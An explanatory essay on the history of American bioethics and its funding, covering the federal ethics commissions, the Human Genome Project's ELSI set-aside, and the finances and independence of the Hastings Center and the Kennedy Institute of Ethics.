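# From private bioethics centres to the Human Genome Project's reserved ethics budget

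## Bioethics, research funding and what independence means

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. In the United States it became an organised field around 1970, when two privately funded centres opened, the Hastings Center near New York City and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in Washington. Public money followed, first through temporary federal commissions and then, from 1990, through the Human Genome Project, which spent part of its budget on studies of its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Since 1993 a statute has reserved at least 5 percent of the genome budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, for such studies. A fixed share of an agency's budget reserved for a stated purpose is called a set-aside.

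When an enterprise funds the people who study it, they may be able to do work that nobody else would pay for, but the funding may also lead them to avoid certain work. Scholars still disagree about whether the genome project's reserved ethics budget produced independent scrutiny or mainly supported people sympathetic to the project. The same doubt applies to proposals to reserve part of AI budgets for safety research.

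### Why bioethics arose

Physicians had written codes of conduct for themselves since antiquity. In the 1960s people outside the profession began to ask whether that was enough, though the first push came from an insider. In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, described 22 experiments in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which researchers at prominent institutions had "risked the health or the life of their subjects" without informed consent, as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017). In two cases that became notorious, doctors had injected cancer cells into patients at a hospital in Brooklyn, and others had deliberately infected residents of the Willowbrook State School, an institution for disabled children, with hepatitis. As Harkness, Lederer and Wikler recount in *Laying ethical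 foundations for clinical research*, a scholarly article Beecher published in 1959 had caused little stir, colleagues attacked him when he took the matter to journalists in 1965, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript. His 1966 article helped to bring about federal rules on consent, but Beecher doubted that fully informed consent was possible and thought a conscientious investigator was a better safeguard than a review committee.

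The Tuskegee study did more to move Congress. In 1932 the U.S. Public Health Service, a federal agency, began following 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of them with syphilis, to record how the disease progresses without treatment. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not offer them penicillin even after it became the standard treatment in 1943. The study continued until 1972, when the Associated Press reported it.

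New treatments also raised questions unrelated to misconduct. In the early 1960s a dialysis centre in Seattle had more patients with failing kidneys than machines, and a committee of mostly lay people chose who would get a place and so, in effect, who would live. Heart transplants, which began in December 1967, made the definition of death urgent because surgeons had to know whether they were allowed to take a heart that a ventilator kept beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Genetics raised further concerns because doctors could screen healthy people for genes that might harm their children, and prenatal tests led to decisions about abortion. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss whether it was safe to continue experiments that join DNA from different organisms. Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, traces the NIH committee that came to oversee those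 experiments to the debate that followed, and notes that its members reviewed the safety of the research but had no mandate to monitor what employers, insurers or others did with genetic information afterwards.

### Temporary commissions

The first public response to these troubles was the commission, a body that Congress creates for a few years to hold hearings and publish reports on a list of subjects. Senator Walter Mondale proposed one in 1968. Brian and Cook-Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, recall that the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg warned Congress against moralisers who would obstruct medicine. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and, twenty years later, head of the NIH side of the genome project, argued that such decisions needed public deliberation. The House did not take up Mondale's idea until Tuskegee shifted opinion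 in its favour.

In July 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's research agency for science and technology, gives the fullest account of its work. The commission was part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose secretary chose its eleven members: five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and one person from public affairs. They met almost monthly and had 16 staff within a year. Their first report, on research with fetuses, came out in May 1975, and by July the department had turned its recommendations into regulations. This speed was due in large part to a clause in the law requiring the secretary to accept the commission's recommendations or publish his reasons for refusing. The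 department began to ignore the clause after the commission disbanded in 1978. The commission's best-known product, the *Belmont Report*, set out ethical principles for research on people and became the reference point for the federal rules.

The fetal research report also illustrates what an outside body is for. Department officials had drafted rules on the subject in 1973 and 1974, and by the Office of Technology Assessment's account they had done a reasonable job, but the draft was met with an outcry. When the commission recommended much the same thing, all sides approved. The main difference was that the proposal now came from outside the department.

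The successor, the President's Commission, met from January 1980 to March 1983 and reported to the president rather than to a department. It covered medical practice as well as research. Every state adopted a statute modelled on its report *Defining Death*, according to Brian and Cook-Deegan. Congress then tried to set up a bioethics body of its own, authorising the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in 1985. Appointing all the members took more than three years, so the committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was due to expire. Congress had told it to study human genetic engineering. At its hearing in 1989, LeRoy Walters of the Kennedy Institute testified that 17 reports on gene therapy already existed and that genetic testing needed attention instead. Soon afterwards, the senators who oversaw the committee deadlocked over abortion when they tried to choose a chairman.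 The committee ended that September without publishing a report, and the country had no national forum for bioethics as the genome project began.

### The genome project and the NIH grant

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, which in humans is about three billion chemical letters long. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort to map the human genome (find where the genes lie) and sequence it (read the letters in order). In the United States, NIH and the Department of Energy shared the work, and Congress had given it a separate line in the budget from fiscal year 1988. Planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. The National Center for Human Genome Research, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute in 1997 (the genome institute for short), ran NIH's part. Everyone expected the project to lead to more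 and cheaper genetic tests. Treatments were likely to come much later, and in the meantime a healthy person with a bad test result might lose a job or an insurance policy.

The project distributed its ethics money mostly as research grants. NIH runs its own laboratories but spends most of its budget on extramural research, which scholars do outside the agency, chiefly at universities. The grant process starts with an announcement describing the work the agency would like to support. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reproduces the first call for ELSI applications, from March 1989. The call was very open. Applicants were to ask, among other things, what concerns the research raised for society and what the policy alternatives were. A revised call in 1990 named nine topics, from fairness in insurance to whether genes determine who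 we are.

Scholars then write applications, and their universities submit them. In a process called peer review, a panel of outside experts scores each application on its merit. The institute's advisory council, a standing group of scientists and members of the public, then reviews the better ones. Finally, the institute's director makes the awards, usually close to the order of the scores, but may depart from that order to fill a gap or avoid duplication. The money goes to the university, typically for several years. The scholar does not need the agency's approval to publish the results.

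Influence over such a programme is therefore spread among agency staff, who write the announcement, outside reviewers, who rank the applications, and applicants, who supply most of the ideas. According to Dolan and colleagues, 68 percent of the genome institute's ELSI money in 2020 went to research that investigators had proposed themselves and 32 percent to work that the programme had initiated. Eric Juengst, an early head of the NIH programme, called it an "un-commission". The label also fits the programme's output, because a commission gives its report to an official who may have to answer it, whereas a grant programme produces hundreds of articles addressed to nobody in particular. The Office of Technology Assessment complained in 1993 that no formal mechanism carried the findings of ELSI grantees back to policymakers.

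### Independence and capture

Dolan and colleagues write that ELSI researchers strive for independence from the science they observe and from financial pressure. That is a reasonable aim, but "independent" is too broad a term to test, because a funder can hold several kinds of power over the people it pays. This section uses "independence" to mean freedom from the funder in five respects, each of which is a question of who decides.

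1. Who fixes the amount? The National Commission had no appropriation of its own and lived on about $5 million from the department it was advising. A statutory share is safer, since no official can shave it in a bad year. It does give the recipients a stake in the growth of the budget they are supposed to examine.

2. Who chooses the topics? Congress gave the President's Commission a list but let it add to the list. One of the additions, on decisions to forgo life-sustaining treatment, was probably the most influential report it wrote.

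3. Who chooses the recipients? For a commission this means the power to appoint members. For a grant programme it means the reviewers, the advisory council and the director who signs the awards, and also whoever picks the reviewers.

4. Who may publish or advise without permission? Most scholars on a grant can publish what they like. Advice to government is more delicate, because officials may regard a group they convened as speaking for them. The freedom to advise is also no promise of a hearing. In 1988 an NIH panel concluded by 17 votes to 4 that the government could acceptably fund transplants of fetal tissue from abortions, given safeguards. The health secretary extended the ban on such funding anyway, and it stayed in force until 1993.

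5. Who can end the funding? The Ethics Advisory Board, a federal body of 1978 to 1980 that was meant to be permanent, had the protection of a regulation: the department could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation until the board had reviewed it. The department disbanded the board all the same, at the direction of the White House science office. It kept the rule. With no board to review them, projects on in vitro fertilisation could get no federal money, and NIH estimated that scientists held back more than 100 applications between 1980 and 1987.

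The Office of Technology Assessment drew up a similar list when it compared the federal bodies: budget, mandate, appointments, place in the bureaucracy, audience, and whether others had a duty to respond. But it wanted to know what makes a commission effective, and effectiveness can conflict with independence. For example, it thought the National Commission's position inside the department had been critical to the commission's success.

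The five answers need not agree. In a hypothetical hospital, for example, the ethics office lives on the income from a bequest, so no administrator can cut its budget or close it, but the by-laws require the hospital director to approve every topic. When patients in the new transplant unit begin to die at twice the expected rate, the office can't investigate without his approval, and he would prefer that it study something else. A philosopher at the same hospital may write about the transplant unit without asking anyone, but she is on a one-year contract and the director decides whether to renew it.

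A body meant to scrutinise an enterprise is captured when it comes to serve that enterprise's interests. Economists developed the idea to explain why regulators so often protect the industries they regulate. Capture doesn't require bribery, since shared training, friendships or the hope of another grant can cause it. It also differs from a lack of independence, which one can mostly identify from statutes, budgets and by-laws, while capture shows only in conduct. The National Commission depended on its department for money and members, but still wrote rules that bound the department's own researchers. Even a richly endowed institute could in principle be captured through the people it invites.

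The best evidence of a grant programme's conduct is its portfolio, meaning all the grants it has made, which shows what it supports and neglects. A portfolio with hardly any hostile studies is suspicious but not conclusive. The agency may have avoided critics, but it is also possible that few critics applied or that reviewers found their proposals weak. The rejected applications would help distinguish these explanations, but NIH keeps them confidential.

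## The Hastings Center

The Hastings Center, the first American bioethics centre, opened without an endowment or university backing. No dean or hospital director could tell it to drop a subject, so it was unusually independent of the medical profession it meant to study. It also had no regular income, and for more than fifty years its staff have had to raise the money for their own salaries.

### Founding and early money

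Daniel Callahan had a doctorate in philosophy from Harvard but didn't want an academic career. Philosophers there analysed concepts and had little interest in what makes a good life. When he complained, a professor told him "We don't do that kind of thing now," as he recalled in an essay for The Hastings Center's fiftieth anniversary in 2019. He became a magazine editor instead. Later he spent a year at the Population Council, a research organisation in New York, studying the ethics of family planning programmes. The Ford Foundation also gave him a grant to write a book on abortion. He wrote it in the library of the New York Academy of Medicine, where he began to notice articles in medical magazines about new ethical problems.

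Callahan recalls in *From the Foundation Up* (2017) that he suggested a centre for such problems to his neighbour Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, at a Christmas party in 1968. In 1969 they founded the Institute of Society, Ethics and the Life Sciences in Hastings-on-Hudson, a suburb of New York City, and people soon called it the Hastings Center. It occupied the second floor of Callahan's house, and Gaylin kept the overflow paperwork in his own house.

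Neither man had run an organisation or raised money. *The Hastings Center and the early years of bioethics* (Callahan, 2012) lists fundraising first among the early tasks, before choosing issues and finding interested people around the country. The centre relied at first on loans and private gifts. Grants followed from foundations and from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that supports scholarship in subjects such as history and philosophy. In 1979 the endowment paid for four young scholars to spend a year at the centre. One of them, Thomas Murray, took charge of the centre twenty years later and recalls the fellowship in Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* (2019). Federal money had therefore reached Hastings a decade before the genome project began, but it came from an agency that had no medical research of its own to defend.

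The founders could have avoided some of this fundraising by joining a university. They stayed out because they feared that the centre would lose its mix of disciplines if it had academic ties, according to the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Centers*. The Kennedy Institute, by contrast, opened at Georgetown in 1971 with a foundation grant of $1.35 million, and got professorships and a degree programme. Hastings scholars had no tenure, so when a project ended, somebody had to find another grant or another way to pay their salaries.

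### The research groups

The centre organised its early work around four subjects: population, the control of behaviour, death and dying, and human genetics. Each had a standing research group of philosophers, lawyers, physicians, scientists and others, most of whom kept their jobs elsewhere. The groups met to debate papers and, where possible, agree on recommendations. One participant remembered early meetings at Callahan's or Gaylin's house. The small permanent staff prepared the meetings, did its own research and edited the *Hastings Center Report*, a journal first published in 1971. Because the centre owned the journal, its scholars could publish work that a medical editor might have rejected.

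The genetics group took up screening early. In the early 1970s several states passed laws requiring Black residents to take a blood test for the sickle cell trait. A person with the trait carries one copy of the gene for sickle cell disease and is usually healthy, but two carriers can have a child with the disease. Some programmes offered little counselling and did little to keep results private, so healthy carriers could come away believing they were ill, or have trouble with employers or insurers. In 1972 the group published recommendations in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It opposed compulsory screening and called for informed consent, counselling, reliable tests and protection of privacy. Most of these concerns arose again when the genome project promised tests for many more conditions.

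### What donors could influence

Donors can influence a research centre's topics without influencing its conclusions, and evidence of influence on topics is much easier to find. Population growth was an early subject at Hastings that later faded, which Callahan attributes mostly to falling birth rates in developed countries. Large American foundations were spending heavily on population in the 1960s, and Callahan had come to the subject through the Population Council and a Ford grant. The available money probably had some effect on the choice of subject, although Callahan had just spent years on family planning and abortion and had little need for a donor to suggest it. His anniversary essay mentions no donor who asked for a topic or objected to a finding, but this is weak evidence that none did, since a founder is unlikely to bring up such things at an anniversary.

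The Hastings Center's current funding is easier to trace, because its annual report for 2024, *Charting a Course* (2025), lists a funder for each of 18 projects. The Dana Foundation, which supports work on the brain, paid for a series of articles on neuroscience and society. The Robert W. Wilson Charitable Trust paid for a study of dementia and assisted dying. The Donaghue Foundation gave $800,000 over five years for work on trust and AI in health care. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of medical treatments, gave $1.5 million for a study of what makes organisations trustworthy.

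Suppose a scholar at the centre wants to study whether hospitals sue too many patients over unpaid bills. Nobody forbids it, but none of the foundations she approaches has a programme on medical debt, while two have programmes on dementia. Her current grant ends in the spring, so she writes a proposal on dementia. The resulting study may be excellent and may criticise every hospital in the country, but it will not examine their lawsuits. Unrestricted gifts are the main protection against this, because the centre can spend them on subjects that no foundation has asked for.

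The Center's 2024 donors include board members, many bioethicists and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, a Los Angeles hospital. Johnson and Johnson is also listed, but the company may only have matched an employee's gift. The list of organisations gives no amounts and includes banks and charitable funds that pass on other people's money. None of this shows that a donor changed a conclusion, and one would need correspondence or successive drafts to show that.

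### Stevens's critique

In *Bioethics in America* (2000), the historian Tina Stevens makes a broader charge that does not depend on donors having interfered. She disputes the familiar account in which bioethics grew out of the challenges to authority of the 1960s, and traces it instead to a much older American ambivalence about progress and to the movement for responsible science that followed the atomic bomb. In her view, bioethics helped those in authority, because physicians and researchers could continue on their course while bioethicists managed the public's fear of new technology. The public was reassured that somebody was watching, but the bioethicists came from the same mainstream as the people they were supposed to guide. According to a notice of the book at vLex, she also thinks the independence of the early bioethicists at Hastings was compromised.

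On this theory, capture happens through a shared outlook. In 2004, a reviewer for the Catholic Health Association thought the most interesting part was her observation that Hastings avoided confrontation. Hastings sought agreement with the medical profession and wrote guidelines to steer medicine toward respecting people's rights.

The centre's first major project, on brain death, fits Stevens's account well. Transplant surgeons urgently needed someone to settle the question. A Harvard committee had proposed criteria in 1968, and in 1972 a Hastings task force published an appraisal that broadly supported them. The task force may have been right, and agreeing with doctors does not prove capture. Still, its appraisal had the practical effect Stevens describes, because surgeons could go ahead with more confidence and the public had an outside body's assurance that this was acceptable.

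A philosopher who spent 1984 at the centre wrote, in a comment on Callahan's anniversary essay, that the affiliation gave people like her enough legitimacy to get job offers from medical schools. This was an achievement for the field, but it also meant that a young scholar might be criticising her future employer.

Callahan's own books are harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Setting Limits* (1987) he argued that a society with finite resources should accept limits on life-extending care for the old. The book sold 36,000 copies and, by his account, drew more attacks than anything else he wrote. Someone whose job was to keep the public calm about medicine would have been unlikely to choose this subject. He also attacked the belief, common among his colleagues, that a choice is right as long as the patient makes it freely. In an extract reprinted in the Center for Genetics and Society's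 *Looking back*, he says this earned him a reputation as an "autonomy-basher". He thought bioethicists who talked only about free choice had stopped asking whether the choices were good, or what kind of society they would produce, though he didn't object to autonomy itself.

But Callahan wrote those books under his own name. A research group had to agree on wording that its physicians and scientists could sign, and such a text tends to become a list of conditions under which a practice may continue. Stevens's description therefore fits the centre's collective reports better than its director's books.

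The screening recommendations of 1972 show why Stevens's thesis is difficult to test. A rule against compulsion restrains the state, but obeying it also makes the state's screening programme more respectable, so the rule can be seen as either a challenge to authority or a service to it. A fairer test is whether the centre has ever exposed a practice that the profession preferred to leave alone. It has done so at least once, though long after Stevens wrote. In 2022 the *Hastings Center Report* published an article estimating that 3.6 million US residents may have received an intimate medical examination without their consent in the previous five years. The article gave patients a new reason to distrust hospitals instead of managing their fears. In April 2024 the federal health department required teaching hospitals to obtain written consent for such examinations, and The Hastings Center credits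 the article with informing the decision.

Defenders of the centre usually stress that nobody controls it. Murray, in The Hastings Center's *What I Learned from Dan Callahan About Bioethics Writing and Leadership*, calls it "fiercely independent" and adds that its head answers to many constituencies, including the board and the Fellows, who are scholars elected by the centre for their contributions. This does not refute Stevens's main point, because she could accept that no outsider gives the centre orders and still object that its people think too much like the doctors they advise.

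### Grants from the genome budget

The ELSI grants put the centre in a different position, because the agency funding its work also funded the science. From 1996 to 1998 the programme funded a Hastings project on prenatal testing, led by Erik Parens, a staff scholar, and Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist and one of the best-known critics of testing for disability. Asch supported a right to abortion but objected to ending a wanted pregnancy because of a single trait, which she thought let one fact about a future child stand for the whole child. She and other critics also argued that parents and doctors overestimated how bad life with a disability usually is.

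The project brought such critics together with defenders of testing. Its 1999 report discussed the disability critique seriously and at length. The members agreed that prospective parents should get better information about life with disabilities, but they could not agree on whether doctors should draw a line between conditions that justify a test and those that do not.

This counts against the simplest version of the capture theory. Prenatal tests were among the first practical uses of genome research, and the genome budget paid for a thorough case against using them in the usual way. Stevens could reply that the agreed advice was about counselling and that testing continued as before. She would be right about the advice, but it is less clear that money was the reason. The members disagreed about abortion and disability, and a privately funded group of the same people would probably have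 divided over the same issues.

The second project, from 1999 to 2003, dealt with behavioural genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in traits such as aggression and intelligence. The centre ran it with the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society. The topic was sensitive for the funder because the programme's advisers and officials had clashed in 1996 over a book on behavioural genetics. The participants examined what the research could support and how people misread it, for example by treating an average difference between groups as a fact about an individual. They also discussed how behavioural genetics had been used to defend inequality.

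Two grants are a small sample, and they don't show which proposals the scholars never wrote. The centre has continued to receive money from the genome institute, including nearly $1.5 million for a three-year study of gene therapy that began in 2024. Divided evenly over the three years, the grant equals about a tenth of the centre's yearly spending. The study covers how much evidence should be enough to approve a therapy, how to monitor its safety afterwards and how patients will be able to afford it. Besides competing for grants, the centre now helps to run the field's shared services, as Hastings scholars work on the Center for ELSI Resources and Analysis, a hub that the genome institute funds through Stanford and Columbia.

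### Finances and independence today

The first of the five questions about independence is who fixes the amount. Unusually, nobody does at the Hastings Center. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Hastings Center Inc* show deficits in six of the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. The table gives the more recent figures in millions of dollars and adds those for 2025.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
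|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.03 | 3.71 | −0.69 |
| 2019 | 8.84 | 3.95 | +4.89 |
| 2020 | 4.59 | 4.29 | +0.30 |
| 2021 | 3.68 | 4.37 | −0.70 |
| 2022 | 3.63 | 4.47 | −0.84 |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 4.65 | −1.24 |
| 2024 | 4.97 | 4.56 | +0.40 |
| 2025 | 5.73 | 5.15 | +0.58 |

The swings in the centre's annual results look worse than they are, because American charities often have to record a gift that covers several years in the year the donor promises it. A very good year may then be followed by several apparent deficits while the centre spends the money. Spending rose fairly steadily, but salaries take up more than three-fifths of it, so the centre has little to cut except staff when a promised gift doesn't arrive.

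The centre's operating revenue in 2024 was $4.53 million, according to its annual report, which excludes most investment gains from that figure. Private grants and gifts made up 62 percent, government grants 27 percent and publications 7 percent. Philanthropy typically provides 45 percent of revenue, according to The Hastings Center's *Who We Are*; the higher figure for 2024 probably includes project grants from foundations that the centre counts separately. No single source dominates, which is the centre's best protection against pressure from any one of them. The federal government comes closest, as the main funder of nine of the 18 projects in 2024, but its money came through seven agencies or offices, and some of it reached Hastings as part of a university's grant.

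The centre's scholars and its funders share the choice of topics. The scholars write the proposals and the funders decide which ones to support, so neither can start an expensive project alone. The choice of people is also divided. The president and the board hire the staff without asking funders, but a foundation or an NIH review panel decides whose project gets the money. The founders also had a say for a long time, since Callahan was still a trustee in 2018 and Gaylin in 2021.

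The centre is about as free as an institution can be to publish and give advice. It owns its journals, and no official has to clear what its scholars tell Congress or the press. In 2026 The Hastings Center ran an essay on its website, under the heading "Keep Politics Out of Science Funding", urging bioethicists to oppose a White House proposal to change the rules for federal grants. Essays there express their authors' opinions, not the centre's. Even so, the centre was publishing criticism of the people who set the terms of federal grants, which provide about a quarter of its money. But no law obliges anyone to reply to the centre, as one did for the National Commission.

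No official can disband the Hastings Center as the health department disbanded the Ethics Advisory Board. At the end of 2024 the centre held $10.8 million in investments, enough for a little over two years of spending, though it probably couldn't use all of the money because donors often restrict what they give. Losing federal grants would therefore shrink the centre well before closing it. Vardit Ravitsky, its president since 2023, told donors in *End-of-Year Appeal* in late 2025 that the federal funding on which the centre had historically relied was "under threat" and that protecting its independence "carries real costs".

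The threat had not yet reduced the centre's federal spending. Federal audit records listed in ProcurementExpress' *The Hastings Center, Inc* and *Audit 403538* (2026) show that the centre spent $942,690 of federal awards in 2022, $1.25 million in 2024 and $1.31 million in 2025. Most research grants run for several years, so the 2025 figure largely reflects agencies' earlier decisions. If agencies have since made fewer new awards, spending will fall when the current projects end.

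## The Kennedy Institute of Ethics

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971. The Kennedy family provided its initial funding, and the university employed its scholars. Both held firm views on subjects the institute would study. The Kennedys opposed abortion and had long campaigned for people with intellectual disabilities. Georgetown is a Jesuit university, and the Catholic Church condemns abortion and artificial contraception.

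### The founding gift

The first director, André Hellegers, was a Dutch-born Catholic obstetrician who had served in the 1960s on the commission that advised Pope Paul VI on birth control. Most of its members wanted to relax the ban on contraception, but the pope kept it, and Hellegers publicly criticised his reasoning. According to Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*, he wanted ethicists, doctors, scientists and demographers to work together at Georgetown because he thought the new questions were too broad for any one discipline.

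The Joseph P. Kennedy Jr. Foundation, the Kennedy family's charity, funded the institute. Eunice Kennedy Shriver was the foundation's executive vice president, and her husband Sargent Shriver, the first head of the Peace Corps, became temporary chairman of the institute's advisory board. He said he had thought of the word "bioethics" at a planning meeting in 1970, though BioEdge's *Sargent Shriver and the birth of bioethics* mentions rival claims.

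The gift is usually put at $1.35 million, which matches the figure in a letter the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation (1972) sent to an adviser six months after announcing it. The grant was to pay for a new building, still years away, and it supported four of the first five scholars, while Georgetown paid the fifth. Shriver was still looking for money for four more senior scholars at $25,000 a year each, four to eight doctoral students at $6,000 to $8,000 a year each, and an information centre at about $75,000 a year, a total of roughly $200,000 to $240,000 a year. If Georgetown had invested the entire gift and spent 5 percent of it annually, it would have had $67,500 a year, too little for three of the additional senior scholars.

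Shriver (1973) explained the family's motives to Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford whose laboratories carried the Kennedy name. Eunice Shriver was outraged that scientists knew so little about pregnancy and why it so often fails, and the family wanted the moral problems studied alongside the biology. The institute therefore began with a centre for bioethics, a centre for population research and laboratories for reproductive biology.

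Georgetown's aims are harder to document. It gained laboratories and a place in a new field where a Catholic university's long tradition of moral theology was an asset. It was also competing to become one of the government's national centres for population studies, and Shriver thought its ability to study the ethics of population policy would help its bid.

### Professors and patrons

At first the family helped choose the scholars. Four of the first five were Roman Catholics and the fifth, LeRoy Walters, was a Mennonite. Shriver wrote that "we" had started with those they could contact and were urgently seeking more Protestants and at least one outstanding Jewish scholar. Lederberg (1972) answered that "sectarian specificity" would worry him just as much at a Jewish university, and offered to suggest independent thinkers instead. But Lederberg himself did little to check the donors. In the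 same letter he asked Shriver for a note of encouragement about an ethics post at Stanford, and Shriver (1979) later reminded him that he had never come to the advisory board's meetings.

Permanent posts reduced the Kennedy family's control over the institute. By 1974 Richard McCormick, a Jesuit theologian, was Rose Kennedy Professor of Christian Ethics, and the physician Leon Kass held another Kennedy chair. A donor cannot dismiss a tenured professor, and a university can do so only for grave reasons. The donor still has some influence through a chair's title, since a chair in Christian ethics will probably go to someone who takes the subject seriously.

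Scholars could also get posts in ordinary departments, whereas at Hastings they would have depended on the next grant. Walters, the first to receive a multi-year appointment, joined the philosophy department in 1975 and became a full professor in 1993, according to Georgetown University Library's *LeRoy Walters Papers*.

A Catholic university could also exert pressure. Charles Curran was a theologian at the Catholic University of America, also in Washington. In 1986 the Vatican declared him unfit to teach Catholic theology because of his views on sexual ethics, and his university suspended him. Philosophers and physicians at Georgetown were probably at less risk, because they did not need the Church licence under which Curran taught.

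### Abortion and disabled newborns

When the foundation and Harvard Divinity School held a conference on abortion in Washington in 1967, Eunice Shriver explained that the foundation took an interest because some people recommended abortion as a way to have fewer children with intellectual disabilities, as Time's *Gynecology* reported. The foundation also financed a film about a newborn with Down syndrome and a blocked intestine. The parents refused surgery that could have corrected the blockage, and the baby died. The film drew on two cases at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Audiences in 1971 were generally critical of the parents and doctors, according to Antommaria's article *Who Should Survive?* in the institute's journal.

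Two holders of Kennedy chairs wrote about such children. In 1974 McCormick argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that doctors need not prolong the life of a newborn who would never be capable of human relationships, or whose whole life would be a struggle to survive. His test would have protected the baby in the film, because people with Down syndrome form relationships.

H. Tristram Engelhardt, a physician and philosopher, went much further. He was Rosemary Kennedy Professor of the Philosophy of Medicine for five years from 1977, according to Bookwire's *Bioethics Yearbook*. Rosemary was the Kennedy sister whose intellectual disability had drawn the family to the cause. In 1975 Engelhardt had argued that newborns are not yet persons in the strict sense, because they are not self-conscious and cannot act on reasons, and that parents may sometimes refuse treatment for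 a severely impaired child. He repeated the argument about persons in a 1978 essay, while he held the chair. It applies even more clearly to fetuses, so it also undercut the family's case against abortion. Jones's *Engelhardt on the Abortion and Euthanasia of Defective Infants* is devoted to his views.

Georgetown gave a Kennedy chair to a man who had already published against the donors' central moral belief and who continued to do so. This is strong evidence that the donors did not control the conclusions of the scholars they funded, at least those in endowed posts. The foundation was more selective about its own events. In January 1975 it paid for an eleven-day ethics course at Georgetown for 40 people, including leaders of American medicine. The invitation from the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation (1974) listed McCormick, Kass, Arthur Dyck of Harvard and Paul Ramsey of Princeton as lecturers,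 and none of them defended abortion.

### The encyclopedia and the library

Early work in bioethics was hard to find because it appeared in journals of law, medicine, philosophy and theology that no single index covered. Warren Reich began the *Encyclopedia of Bioethics* within the institute's first year and published it in 1978, with more than 300 entries. It had separate articles on Jewish, Roman Catholic and Protestant views of abortion. Its funders included the Kennedy Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities. Shriver called it "our Encyclopedia" when he sent Lederberg a brochure.

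The institute's library opened in 1973 with Kennedy money, but the federal government soon became its main customer. NIH's National Library of Medicine sponsored an annual bibliography and the BIOETHICSLINE database, for which the institute's staff prepared records from 1975 to 2000. In 1985 the institute's library won a five-year federal grant to serve as a national reference centre. NIH later extended the grant and turned it into a contract that ran until 2009, according to the Bioethics Research Library's *About the library*. Bioethics Today's *They Came Around...to Giving a Contract to Georgetown's Kennedy Institute* reported that one award was worth $8 million.

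NIH paid the institute for a service and relied on its judgement about what belonged in the field. Under a 1991 contract, summarised on Grantome, the institute's staff helped to decide which publications the database should include and which subject terms to use. This gave them modest power, since a reader in a hospital or a congressional office would find the articles the staff had helped to select.

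The institute's indexing appears to have stopped when the federal contract ended. EthxWeb, which combines the institute's old records, covers material from 1974 to 2009, according to Georgetown University Library's *BELIT*. The library survived under a new name, the Bioethics Research Library, and now has more than 31,000 books.

### The four principles

The institute's most influential product was a textbook. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher, and James Childress, a Protestant theologian, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. In Bioethics Today's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, they recall that Hellegers and Walters recruited them both into bioethics. Salaries were the main support for the book. Beauchamp had a post in Georgetown's philosophy department, and Childress was Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. Professor of Christian Ethics from 1975 to 1979. They proposed four principles:

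- Respect for autonomy means letting people who are able to decide for themselves do so, with the information they need.
- Nonmaleficence means not inflicting harm.
- Beneficence means acting for other people's good, and weighing the benefits of an action against its risks and costs.
- Justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another. When principles conflict, one has to make them more specific or decide which matters more in the circumstances. For the baby in the foundation's film, respect for autonomy is little help because a newborn cannot choose. Beneficence favours an operation that would save the baby's life, and nonmaleficence is a reason against leaving the baby to starve. Justice requires doctors to ask whether they would have operated on a child with the same blockage but without Down syndrome. These last three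 principles all support operating. The principles give less guidance when treatment would be painful and probably fail, because the book offers no scale for weighing the pain against a small chance of success.

### Evans's argument

John Evans, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks this approach succeeded because officials needed something like it. He made the case in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2000 and in *Playing God?* (2002), which follows the debate over human genetic engineering from 1959 to 1995 by tracking which authors other writers cited. In the 1960s, he argues, theologians and scientists debated ends, such as whether people should redesign their own species and for what purpose. Scientists feared that such a public debate would lead to restrictions on research and preferred to deal with government advisory commissions.

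A commission has to justify its advice to citizens of every religion and none. According to Evans, it therefore needs a short list of aims that it can present as shared by everyone, so that it only has to ask whether a technique serves those aims. Bioethicists could argue this way and gained influence, while theologians who wanted to question the aims themselves lost it.

In 1980 the heads of Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations warned President Carter that people might soon use genetic engineering to "play God". The President's Commission replied in 1982 with *Splicing Life*, which found the phrase too vague to guide policy and broke the worry down into more specific concerns, many of them about consequences. Judged by those concerns, treating a sick patient's body cells with new genes looked much like any other medical treatment. Earlier, in a 1974 law, Congress had told the National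 Commission to identify the basic ethical principles that should govern research on people. Beauchamp drafted the commission's *Belmont Report* while he was writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with Childress. The report's three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

One objection to Evans is that the four principles can't do what he says officials want from them. In 1990 the philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who popularised the name "principlism" for the approach, complained that the principles were a checklist of things to think about and could not settle a conflict. Beauchamp and Childress also deny that they offer a formula. But this weakens Evans's argument less than it seems to, because an official who must defend a decision can use a respectable vocabulary even if it would have supported the opposite decision equally well.

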